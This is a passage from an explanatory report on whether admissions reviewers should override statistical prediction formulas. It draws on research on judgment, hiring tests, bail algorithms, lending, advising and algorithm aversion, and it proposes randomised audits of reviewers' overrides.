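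*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics for 259 prediction tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, matching was .81, consistency .80 and leftover insight .05. If the university's reviewers are typical in these respects and the formula's validity is .58, the first part of the equation gives .81 × .80 × .58, or about .38. Leftover insight adds a little over .02, so the reviewers' validity is about .40. To equal the formula's validity, they would need leftover insight (C) of about .42, more than eight times the average.

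C matters most for overrides, because a reviewer with valid private information should depart from the usual weights in the right direction. C varied, averaging .13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers, and .17 among experts. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that some judges were using information the researchers had left out. So experienced reviewers probably notice things outside the formula. But the experts' average weights matched the outcome less well than the novices' did (.68 against .83), and overall the experts were no more accurate.

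Experience may not improve reviewers' judgment. In the studies that gave judges a chance to learn, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that judges performed better after being told how each case turned out. Telling judges how the cues relate to the outcome did help them use the cues. An admissions officer who follows the careers of admitted students for 20 years learns only how cases turned out, and only for the students who were admitted. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues, but judges in field studies were about as accurate as those in the laboratory.

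Kuncel and colleagues also suspect that reviewers lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent, and they think averaging several raters' judgements has the most potential to improve them. If one reviewer is too hard on applicant 104 after a run of strong files, another who reads the file at a different point will probably not make the same mistake.

### Why a model of the judge tends to beat the judge

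If inconsistency makes reviewers less accurate, a university could try to remove only the inconsistency by fitting a formula to their past ratings, much as St George's and the makers of GRADE did, and using the formula in their place. Such a formula is built without data on later outcomes, yet it usually predicts them better than the people whose ratings it was fitted to. Kaufmann and Wittmann found this in 42 of 52 tasks.

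Dawes compared reviewers with a formula in a 1971 study of graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. In spring 1969, the faculty rated 111 students admitted between 1964 and 1967 on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from information in each student's application, using the score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admission test), the undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. For some students, he also had the average rating that the admissions committee gave before admitting them.

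The table compares this study with two others that Dawes reports. In those, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at Illinois from ten measures, which included test scores, grades and personality ratings.

| Method | Oregon committee, later faculty ratings | Illinois judges, grades | Oregon judges, grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges | .19 | .33 | .37 |
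| Model of the judges | .25 | .50 | .43 |
| Random weights | .39 | .51 | .51 |
| Equal weights | .48 | .60 | .60 |
| Fitted weights, tested on new cases | .38 | .57 | .57 |

In 1971 Dawes explained the gain from the first row to the second as the removal of noise. He argued that judges follow sound principles but apply them poorly, because they get tired, bored or headachy, or have just read several strong applications, while a model of the judge applies the same principles without these lapses. A year later he took this back in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build 10,000 formulas for each data set with random weights, except that every cue counted in the right direction. On average these formulas predicted about as well as the models of the judges, and often better. The gain therefore came from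 adding up sensible cues the same way every time, rather than from the judges' particular weights.

Changing the weights in a formula changes its predictions surprisingly little. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated cues double and another counts the second double, their predictions still correlate .80. A new programme with no past students to learn from can therefore put the cues on a common scale, weight them equally, and expect to lose little accuracy.

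This insensitivity to weights has limits, which the Oregon committee seems to have reached. Making the committee consistent would have raised its correlation only from .19 to .25, while equal weights reached .48. If these figures are right, the committee's main problem was how it weighted the three facts. Among the Illinois judges, consistency made the larger difference. A university that wants to improve its reviewers would have to find out whether their main problem is poor weights or inconsistency. Kaufmann and Wittmann's averages suggest that replacing people with models of themselves helps novices much more than experts, adding .12 to the correlation for novices and only .03 for experts.

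None of the Illinois judges beat equal weights, and neither did any of the Oregon judges who repeated the task. This counts against a frequent reply from Dawes's critics, that better judges would have done better. A university vice-president told him that the research proved only that he had used poor judges. A fairer complaint is that these judges were students working from ten numbers, without essays, letters or interviews, so they had no chance to use private information.

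More complex formulas may not change these results much if the inputs stay the same. In the Danish study, the transformer did only slightly better than the logistic regression. New inputs could matter more. The samples that Kuncel and colleagues pooled run from 1943 to 2003, when scoring an essay meant paying someone to read it. If a language model can usefully rate an essay or interview transcript, the formula can include that rating, and reviewers lose part of the informational advantage they had in the older comparisons.

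### What happens when only admitted students have grades

The Oregon committee's correlation of .19 rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. With so few students, that figure is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .56, a range that includes the formula's results.

The other reason is selective labels. Dawes could follow only students the committee had admitted, so nearly everyone in the sample had a good committee rating. When a rating varies so little, its correlation with later performance is weakened, an effect called range restriction. Range restriction also lowers the formula's measured validity, but usually by less, because the committee did not select on the formula.

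The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee's rating and a formula each correlate .50 with grades among all applicants, and .60 with each other. The university admits the top tenth by the committee's rating. Among those admitted, the rating will correlate only about .23 with grades, and the formula about .34. A researcher who looked only at the admitted students would wrongly conclude that the formula was better.

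Kuncel and colleagues did not have the data to correct for range restriction, and they argue that a correction could only widen the formula's lead. That is true if selection narrowed the range of both predictors about equally, but where the judges' own ratings decided who got in, a correction could shrink the lead. This problem does not affect the Illinois study, because its judges had no part in admitting the students whose grades they predicted, and the formula's lead was larger there than at Oregon. Range restriction therefore weakens the evidence from Dawes's committee more than it weakens the general finding.

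### The students Houston first rejected

The best remedy is to see how rejected applicants would have done. The University of Texas medical school in Houston had the chance in 1979, when the Texas legislature told it to take 50 more students after it had chosen its class of 150. The school had interviewed about 800 applicants and ranked them. By then, those still available were mostly near the bottom of the list, so it admitted 50 whom it had turned down.

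DeVaul and colleagues followed both groups through medical school and a year of further training in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (1987). They found no meaningful difference in dropout rates or in classroom or clinical performance. Differences in academic record and background explained only 28% of the gap between the two groups' committee ratings, and the interviewers' preferences explained the rest.

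Fifty students are too few to reveal a small difference, and most medical students graduate. But the two groups came from such distant parts of the ranking that a gap in performance should have been visible if the ranking was even modestly valid. The episode shows that interviewers can feel sure about differences between qualified applicants that have little to do with later performance. It does not show that a formula would have chosen better, because nobody ranked the same 800 people by formula.

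Interviews elsewhere have done somewhat better. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (2018), a review written for medical schools, estimates the validity of traditional interviews at about .29 after correcting for imprecise outcome measures and range restriction. It also estimates a correlation of about .42 between two interviews of the same person when the interviewers, questions and day all differ. If an interviewer rates applicant 104 two standard deviations above average and wants to override the formula, a second interviewer would on average rate the same applicant only 0.84 standard deviations above average.

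## Measuring whether overrides improve the choice

Reviewers who predict less accurately than the model across all files can still improve its choices by overriding it in the right few cases. This depends on how much information they have that the model lacks, and how much error they add when they use that information.

### The condition for a useful override

Some of what the model misses about an applicant is luck. The rest is something a reviewer could find out, such as why applicant 104's marks fell:

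grades = model's prediction + private information + luck

Reviewers never see private information in a pure form. They form an impression from letters and essays, and the impression includes mistakes of their own:

impression = private information + reviewer's error

A reviewer who adds their whole impression of an applicant to the prediction removes the error caused by missing private information but adds their own error. If the two are unrelated, predictions improve only when private information varies more across applicants than the reviewer's error does. For example, if private information has a standard deviation of 0.1 grade points and the reviewer's error has one of 0.2, the reviewer would make predictions worse despite knowing something the model doesn't.

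The reviewer could avoid this by discounting the impression. The best share of it to keep is

0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

If the reviewer thinks applicant 104 will do 0.2 points better than predicted, the reviewer should therefore raise the prediction by 0.04. That is more than the gap between applicants 104 and 100, which is less than 0.01, so the override should improve the choice on average unless the reviewer has also heard something good about applicant 100. Applicant 400 is 0.3 points behind, so the reviewer's impression would have to be 1.5 points above the prediction to justify admission, which would almost never happen with these figures.

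Nobody knows the two standard deviations for a real reviewer, and counting overrides does not reveal them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses a simple model to show that managers override a test more often when they are better informed, but also when they are biased or mistaken. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at how the people they hired turned out.

### Hiring managers who went against a test

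Hoffman and colleagues tested whether overrides improved hiring at 15 firms that hired people for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm rated 48% of them green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour alongside the CV and the interview, and could still hire anyone they liked. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

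The main outcome was how long people stayed in the job. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and the firms had paid for weeks of training by then, so they had good reason to want people to stay. The test was informative, since people hired with it stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it, after adjustment for differences between sites and periods.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. To compare managers with different pools, they divided by the largest number of exceptions the pool allowed:

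exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ maximum possible

An exception is counted each time a hired applicant is rated below one who was passed over. In a pool of 10 greens, 6 yellows and 4 reds with five jobs to fill, the worst possible choice is all 4 reds and a yellow, which makes 4 × 15 + 1 × 10 = 70 exceptions. A manager who hires 4 greens and 1 yellow makes 1 × 6 = 6 exceptions, about 9% of that maximum. One who hires 2 greens, 2 yellows and 1 red makes 2 × 8 + 1 × 12 = 28, or 40%. The average rate across real pools was 22%.

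Managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same site with similar applicant pools, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter tenure. Introducing the test also helped much less at sites where managers made exceptions more often.

Managers might have been choosing people who would leave early but work fast. The researchers also had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Output per hour was slightly lower under managers who made more exceptions, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a gain of more than about 2% of a standard deviation in output for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate, so faster work cannot have made up for the shorter tenure.

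The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. If a manager offers the job to every green applicant, several decline, and the manager then hires a yellow, the data show an exception even though the manager followed the test exactly. Sites where many good applicants decline may also be sites where people leave sooner, which would link exceptions to shorter stays without any bad judgement by managers. Comparing managers within a site removes much of this problem. The result also held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which covered 84% of hires. But even in those pools, greens can decline: if three of ten do, only seven are left for eight jobs.

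Some applicants were passed over one month and hired from the same pool later, which allows a closer check on individual exceptions. Greens hired this way stayed about 4% longer than the yellows managers had preferred to them, a difference too small to be sure of. Where managers had preferred a red applicant, the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. If managers had made exceptions because they knew better, the applicants they preferred should have stayed longer.

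These results are evidence against making frequent exceptions, but they don't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made two well-founded exceptions a year would have a low exception rate and good hires. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' private information may be more useful in skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork. They add that the managers they studied generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

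### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody saw

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. Bail decisions therefore have a single agreed target, which admissions decisions usually lack.

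It also has a severe selective labels problem. To find out how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers needed outcomes for defendants whom the algorithm would have released but a judge had detained, and those outcomes were never observed. They solved this by using the court's schedule, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them, from just above 70% to over 95%.

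Among defendants whose scores fall below a given cut-off, the larger the share a judge releases, the closer the misconduct rate among those released comes to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct rate against release rate for all 62 judges, drew a line through the points and read off the value at a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing (just over 80% of the total) and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated this at several cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each level of leniency.

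They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. In this comparison, a judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people than the algorithm's designers intended does exactly as well as the algorithm. A judge can do better or worse only by ranking defendants differently.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. An estimated 69% would have seen less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random, although this estimate has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the court had released everyone.

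The estimates depend on extending the line to 100%. Several judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to be extended far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be estimated only as somewhere between 0% and 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about the detained defendants.

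The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this was more than luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half. The better judges did not override less often than the others. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no clear difference.

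The two groups also treated the facts in the algorithm almost identically, so the researchers looked at what else the judges used. They modeled the judges' decisions from the algorithm's facts alone, much as Dawes had done for his admissions committee, and applied the model to the same cases. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, which is the usual result, but the better judges did better than theirs, as one would expect if they had private information and used it well.

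Every judge had a report with details that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these details did little to predict misconduct. They gave less weight to warnings from pretrial staff, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it. They also reacted to unrelated events. After a hearing in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

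A university could copy part of this method at no cost by assigning files to reviewers at random. The extrapolation would not work, though, because when reviewers admit about 10% of applicants, a line fitted to their results would have to extend to a 100% admission rate, which is too far to be reliable. Angelova and colleagues add that the comparison becomes harder where decision makers may pursue several aims, giving college admissions as an example.

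### Lenders who improved on the model

Research on lending is more favourable to discretion. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues report a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the borrower and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

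In a 2026 ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Disagreement tended to help when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other, as they might if it recommended refusing a borrower whose listed factors were mostly favourable. Showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

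This kind of override is more like correcting a data error than acting on a feeling about a file, because the evaluator can point to something wrong in the model's output. It also seems to require that evaluators have both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang describe a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators did significantly better when they had both.

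In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to 428 businesses that sell goods on credit. A random half of the businesses got a slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommended credit line for each customer. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in their portfolios than in those of the businesses without the slider.

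The improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, on which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, discretion made payment performance worse, but those lenders also gained more sales orders. They may have accepted more risk to win business, in which case a default would not prove that they had misjudged the customer.

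A published comment, *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private information explains the result. Lenders made their biggest extra adjustments for newer clients, although they should have known their long-standing clients best. Costello and colleagues had noticed this too. Lenders told them that they investigate new customers closely, and the model has few past transactions to learn from for those customers. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on lenders' accounts of their own behavior.

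Loan officers can also introduce error along with information. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that let an algorithm make all its small-business loan decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, when it brought people back. An officer now reads the algorithm's report, interviews the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan approved in 2024 with the profit they calculated it would have made on the algorithm's terms, and found that the officers added profit on average.

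Reviewers added more profit when their notes recorded information such as support from the borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same home town as the borrower, when they asked again for figures the algorithm had already processed, and at the busiest hours of the day. Each sign of extra information was associated with a gain of 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation in added profit. Home-town ties and other conflicts of interest were associated with losses of 9.7% to 16.2%.

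Selective labels limit this study because it covers only approved loans. If an officer rejected someone who would have repaid, the data don't include the lost profit. The average therefore measures how well officers set the terms of the loans they approved, mostly the amount, and is little evidence of how well they chose whom to approve. Admissions reviewers don't set terms and only choose whom to admit.

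### Advisers at Georgia State University

The closest evidence from higher education is about helping students rather than selecting them. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, trained advisers used a risk model and regular reviews to support 520 students who entered in 2016, while 517 others got standard advising. After four years, the supported students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher, and after six years more of them had graduated. Eleven institutions ran the programme, but the benefits were significant only at Georgia State.

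In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined whether the advisers had used information that an algorithm would lack. They adapted a test that Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed in *Auditing for Human Expertise* for emergency doctors treating patients with internal bleeding. The researchers paired students who looked almost the same in the data. When an adviser had recommended a schedule to only one student in a pair, they checked how each did that term. They then repeatedly swapped the advice at random within pairs. If the real advice matches outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled versions, it is related to something missing from the data.

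Advisers had logged 20 types of intervention, and five passed this test. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions (67%), hence the estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly guided by context the model lacked. The advisers' notes support this estimate because they mention personal circumstances, money problems and career goals. For example, one student could not walk far for medical reasons, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

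The 67% is a kind of upper estimate, because passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. Students who already intend to come back next term are more likely to ask for a schedule, which would link schedules with staying on even if the advice were useless. Three of the five interventions were associated with worse outcomes, perhaps because advisers had spotted students in trouble. The researchers also matched students only on what the university knew at enrolment, so an adviser could have passed the test by reacting to a bad first-term grade, as could any algorithm with access to current grades.

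### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The bail study compares judges with the algorithm alone. Costello and colleagues compare lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. The Georgia State study tested only whether reviewers had information that the prediction lacked, and did not compare them with an algorithm acting alone. Most of the bail judges might have passed the Georgia State test, since reviewers can have private information and still make choices worse. In the earlier example, the reviewer's error was twice as large as the information.

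The settings also differ in how much the decision-makers could learn about each case. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The Chinese loan officers interviewed each borrower, and the advisers held more than 5,000 meetings with their students. The information the model already uses also matters, as the results for firms without social media suggest. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) similarly found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information did.

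An interview is not enough by itself, however, because the hiring managers held interviews too. They generally never worked with the people they hired, whereas trade creditors lose their own money if a customer fails to pay, and advisers met the same students again. A change at the Chinese company partly tests whether such consequences matter. From July 2024, it counted the quality of approved loans when it assessed its officers. The officers' extra information then became more valuable and their conflicts of interest less harmful, but distrust of the algorithm and fatigue did more damage than before. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, provides similar evidence. The algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, and its lead was larger where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

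Admissions reviewers fall somewhere in between. They have essays and letters, which is more than the bail judges had, but they seldom meet applicants or find out how their choices turned out. This evidence suggests that most of their overrides would do little good and a minority would help. A university will have to measure its own reviewers' overrides to know whether they improve its choices.

### An audit that fills in the missing outcome

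When an applicant loses a place to an override, the university never sees the grades that applicant would have earned there. It can address this by approving only a random half of the requested overrides.

When the reviewer asks to admit applicant 104, the admissions office logs the request, the reason and the applicant who would lose the place, here applicant 100. It then draws lots to decide which of the two gets the offer. With ten requests, the office pairs each one at random with one of the last ten places on the model's list before it draws. Nobody learns how both members of a pair would have done, but over many requests, the places filled by reviewers and those filled by the model differ only by chance and by who chose. The difference in average grades therefore estimates the effect of overrides.

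The draw should exclude corrections of data errors and overrides that serve another goal, such as the promise to rural schools. The office has to set these requests aside before it draws, or reviewers will claim exemptions after they lose.

The difficulty is the number of places the audit needs. The standard formula, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

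places per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations of grades. For a difference of 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392, or about 400 in each arm. Suppose a faculty runs six programmes like the one in the example, and reviewers request ten overrides a year in each. At 60 requests a year, the audit would take over 13 years.

| True difference (standard deviations) | In grade points | Places per arm | Years at 60 requests |
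|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 63 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 392 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1,568 | 52 |
| 0.067 | 0.04 | 3,528 | 118 |

The last row shows the override of applicant 104 from the start of this section, which was worth 0.04 points. Overrides of that quality are worth making, although no single faculty could prove that they improve the choice.

Declined offers make the effect of overrides harder to measure. If the reviewer's candidate declines and the place goes to the next person on the model's list, that place still belongs in the reviewer's arm, because dropping it would bias the random comparison. When only half the candidates accept, the measured difference halves and the audit needs four times as many places to detect it. Reviewers can limit this loss by naming a reserve candidate with each request. Reviewers who know that half their requests will fail may also make more of them,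 adding weaker cases to the log than they would normally put forward.

A shorter audit can still rule out large effects. After three years the faculty would have about 90 places in each arm. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.18 points either way. If the reviewers' choices averaged 0.05 points lower, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.23 to a gain of 0.13. Most of the effects people disagree about fall within that range.

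### What a small institution can do

Pooling requests across faculties is the most direct solution. If ten faculties of this size agreed on the same rules and put their grades on a common scale, they would collect 600 requests a year and, by their second admissions round, have the 800 or so that the audit needs. The pooled average might not apply to each faculty, though. Georgia State's results would have been easy to miss in an average over all eleven institutions in its trial.

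First-term marks arrive years before degrees do, so using them as the outcome shortens the wait for each student's result, but the university still needs results from just as many students. It may need more, because one term's marks are a noisier measure than a whole year's. Earlier outcomes make most sense when the university's real target is completion and it has checked that early marks predict who finishes.

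The test by Alur and colleagues needs no lottery. The university asks reviewers to rate every applicant before they see the model's score. It then looks only at students whose scores were high enough for admission regardless of their ratings, so the ratings did not affect whose university grades it can see. It pairs students who have nearly the same marks and test results but different ratings. If the ratings add no information beyond those marks and results, the higher-rated student should get better grades at university in about half the pairs. With 50 pairs, the higher-rated student would do better in 33 or more by chance less than 2% of the time.

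Passing the test would show that reviewers know something, but that is only half of the condition for a useful override. The same ratings can help with the other half if reviewers give them in grade points, such as "0.2 better than predicted". The university can then compare each rating with the difference between the student's actual and predicted grades. If students whom reviewers marked up by 0.2 beat their predictions by only 0.04 on average, reviewers should adjust predictions by a fifth of their impressions, as in the earlier example. If this share is above one half, private information outweighs error, and even undiscounted impressions improve the predictions.

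This takes far less time than the lottery because it uses every admitted student, not just the few for whom a reviewer requested an override. With the figures used here, 600 students would put the estimated share within about 0.2 of the true value, which is enough to distinguish one fifth from one half after a single year. A programme with 100 places would need six years. However, the method assumes that reviewers judge routine files as well as the ones they feel strongly about. They may judge better when they care enough to request an override, or they may just be more confident, and the university would need the lottery to find out which.

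## Why reviewers want control, and what it costs in accuracy

A university can measure its reviewers' overrides only if the reviewers work with a formula, and most people who select applicants do not. Neumann and colleagues ran two surveys of people who had taken part in at least five hiring decisions in the previous two years. The first reached 93 people, nearly all German, and the second reached 230, mostly American. In the first group, 87% said the method they used most often was some form of holistic judgement, as did 82% of the second, and the most common form was a team discussion. Just over half of the first group belonged to a LinkedIn group for people interested in evidence-based selection, so they should have been more willing than most to use a formula. Neumann and colleagues also cite research suggesting that admissions officers very rarely use a fixed rule to combine information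 about applicants.

Psychologists call this reluctance to use formulas algorithm aversion. People avoid formulas for several reasons, not just a dislike of machines, and giving reviewers more control would remove only some of those reasons.

### The reasons selectors give

In the first survey, the most common reasons were practical. Among the 86 people who did not always use a formula, 35% said they could not or did not want to put all their information into numbers, and 30% said they had no formula to use. Another 24% thought that supervisors, colleagues or others involved would not accept one, and 21% believed that a formula combined with their own judgement gave the best decisions. Only 5% worried about seeming less competent and 3% about losing professional status. Respondents in the second survey were more concerned about their own position, with 23% saying that a formula would reduce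 their status and 23% that it would reduce their autonomy.

The first survey is probably the better guide. After reading an explanation of holistic and mechanical methods, respondents classified three invented hiring decisions as holistic, mechanical or impossible to tell. In the first group, 43% got all three right, compared with 7% in the second group and about 4% expected from guessing. In the second group, 70% got at least one right, the same share expected from guessing, yet 90% of the graduates in that group said their studies had covered the distinction. Neumann and colleagues found similar results when they kept only people with at least two right answers, but about a quarter of people who guessed every answer would pass that filter.

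The researchers also held discussions with 21 Dutch psychologists. One objected that employers change what they are looking for too often to build and test a formula, and may fill a particular post only once or twice a year. This objection is fair for a small employer but weaker for a degree programme that chooses 100 students from 1,000 applicants every year. Several participants were open to using a rule, and some liked the idea of one they could override if they gave their reasons.

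Letting reviewers override predictions will not solve the problem if a university has no formula or its reviewers don't turn their impressions into ratings. The university first has to supply the formula and a rating scale. The case for giving reviewers control depends on the other reasons, which psychologists have studied mainly in experiments.

### Losing autonomy and looking dispensable

*Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions*, a master's thesis from the University of Groningen (Budzynski, 2022), describes the main findings. Nolan and Highhouse (2014) found that people felt less autonomous when a hiring procedure was more structured. People were more willing to use a rule if they could choose its weights than if someone else chose them. They were most willing to use a procedure in which the organisation chose the interview topics and the interviewers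 decided how much each answer counted.

People will accept rules about which information to collect, but want to combine it themselves. Kuncel and colleagues concluded that people are better at finding relevant information than at combining it, so reviewers seem most attached to the step where a formula would most improve predictions.

Reviewers may also fear that a formula will make them look dispensable, which Paul Meehl called the "threat of technological unemployment" in 1986. Someone who has spent 20 years learning to read applications may not welcome evidence that a clerk applying a formula predicts grades better. Nolan, Carter and Dalal found in 2016 that people give managers less credit for a hiring decision when the managers have relied on a rule. Managers expect this, which makes them less willing to use one. Similarly, a reviewer who fought for applicant 104 can take some of the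 credit if that applicant turns out to be brilliant, but would get little credit for accepting the formula's choice of applicant 100.

### Losing trust after a mistake

People also turn against formulas after seeing them fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave people a choice between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were especially reluctant to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. They lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives two likely reasons: people expect too much accuracy from algorithms at the start, and they doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

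A formula used in admissions will make many mistakes. With 1,000 applicants for 100 places, a formula with a validity of .50 would pick only about 32 of the 100 applicants who would get the best grades. A reviewer working alone with a validity of .35 would pick about 24, but may compare the formula with perfect prediction instead of with their own record. The formula's mistakes are also easy to notice, because some of the students it chose will do badly in their first year.

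A university that audits its overrides needs outcomes to find out whether they help, but showing those outcomes to reviewers case by case could put them off the formula. In a 2021 review of research on selection methods, Neumann found that people who received feedback about outcomes were less likely to use evidence-based procedures. Showing reviewers the formula's record next to their own may not be enough to persuade them to use it, since people in the 2015 experiments avoided an algorithm even after seeing it outperform human judgment.

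### Letting people change the forecast

The same researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In three further studies, they paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. According to Budzynski, it made little difference how far people could change the forecasts, so they seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

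A replication found that more people chose to use a model when they could adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Participants saw the time of day, the type of day and four facts about the weather, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that average demand was 190 bikes and that a model using the same facts was off by 80 bikes on average. Before making 20 predictions, people in two of the groups chose whether to use the model or rely on themselves. In the group that would have to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% in the group that could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

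Half of the participants also saw charts showing how the model used each fact. A slightly larger share of them chose the model, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Explaining a university's formula may therefore not persuade reviewers to accept it, although the university can have other reasons to explain it.

Most of the changes people made to the bicycle predictions made them worse. Even so, 68 of the 280 participants were more accurate than the model. Some were probably lucky, since 20 predictions are not many. But 67 of the 68 had seen the model's predictions, which suggests that the predictions were a useful starting point.

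These experiments measured what people did with money at stake, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. However, the participants who predicted bicycle rentals were not risking their professional standing. An admissions officer has more to lose by deferring to a model, and might therefore want either more control or no model at all.

### Students predicting first-year grades

Researchers at Groningen used a task much closer to admissions. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, asked students to predict the first-year grades of real university applicants from their school grades, admission test scores and personal statements. In the first study, 150 students went through five procedures:

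- making each prediction in their heads;
- choosing percentage weights for the three kinds of information separately for each applicant;
- choosing one set of weights for all applicants;
- adjusting a statistical model's predictions as much as they liked;
- imagining that the model made the predictions and they could not change them.

The second study had 192 students. It dropped the separate weights for each applicant, which had not looked promising, and limited how far students could adjust the model. Only half of the students learned how well each kind of information predicts grades, while everyone in the first study had known this.

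Students felt about equally autonomous under every procedure except the fixed model. Compared with choosing one set of weights, the fixed model lowered perceived autonomy by 1.17 standard deviations in the first study and 1.35 in the second, which are very large effects. Students were also less willing to use the fixed model, by 0.54 and 0.81 standard deviations.

The model still predicted better than the students under every procedure. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures*, the article on these experiments, reports that choosing one set of weights or adjusting the model generally gave slightly more valid predictions than pure holistic judgement. Knowing how well each kind of information predicts grades helped a little when students chose weights, but not when they judged holistically or adjusted the model. This makes sense because a rule applies a better weight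 to every applicant, while people judging holistically apply it inconsistently.

The students only imagined working under the fixed model, after hearing about several procedures that gave them more to do. This comparison may have made the fixed model look worse than it would to someone who had used it for a year. Each student also made predictions for only five applicants in the first study and ten in the second, so the differences in validity between procedures are hard to measure.

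### People with hiring experience

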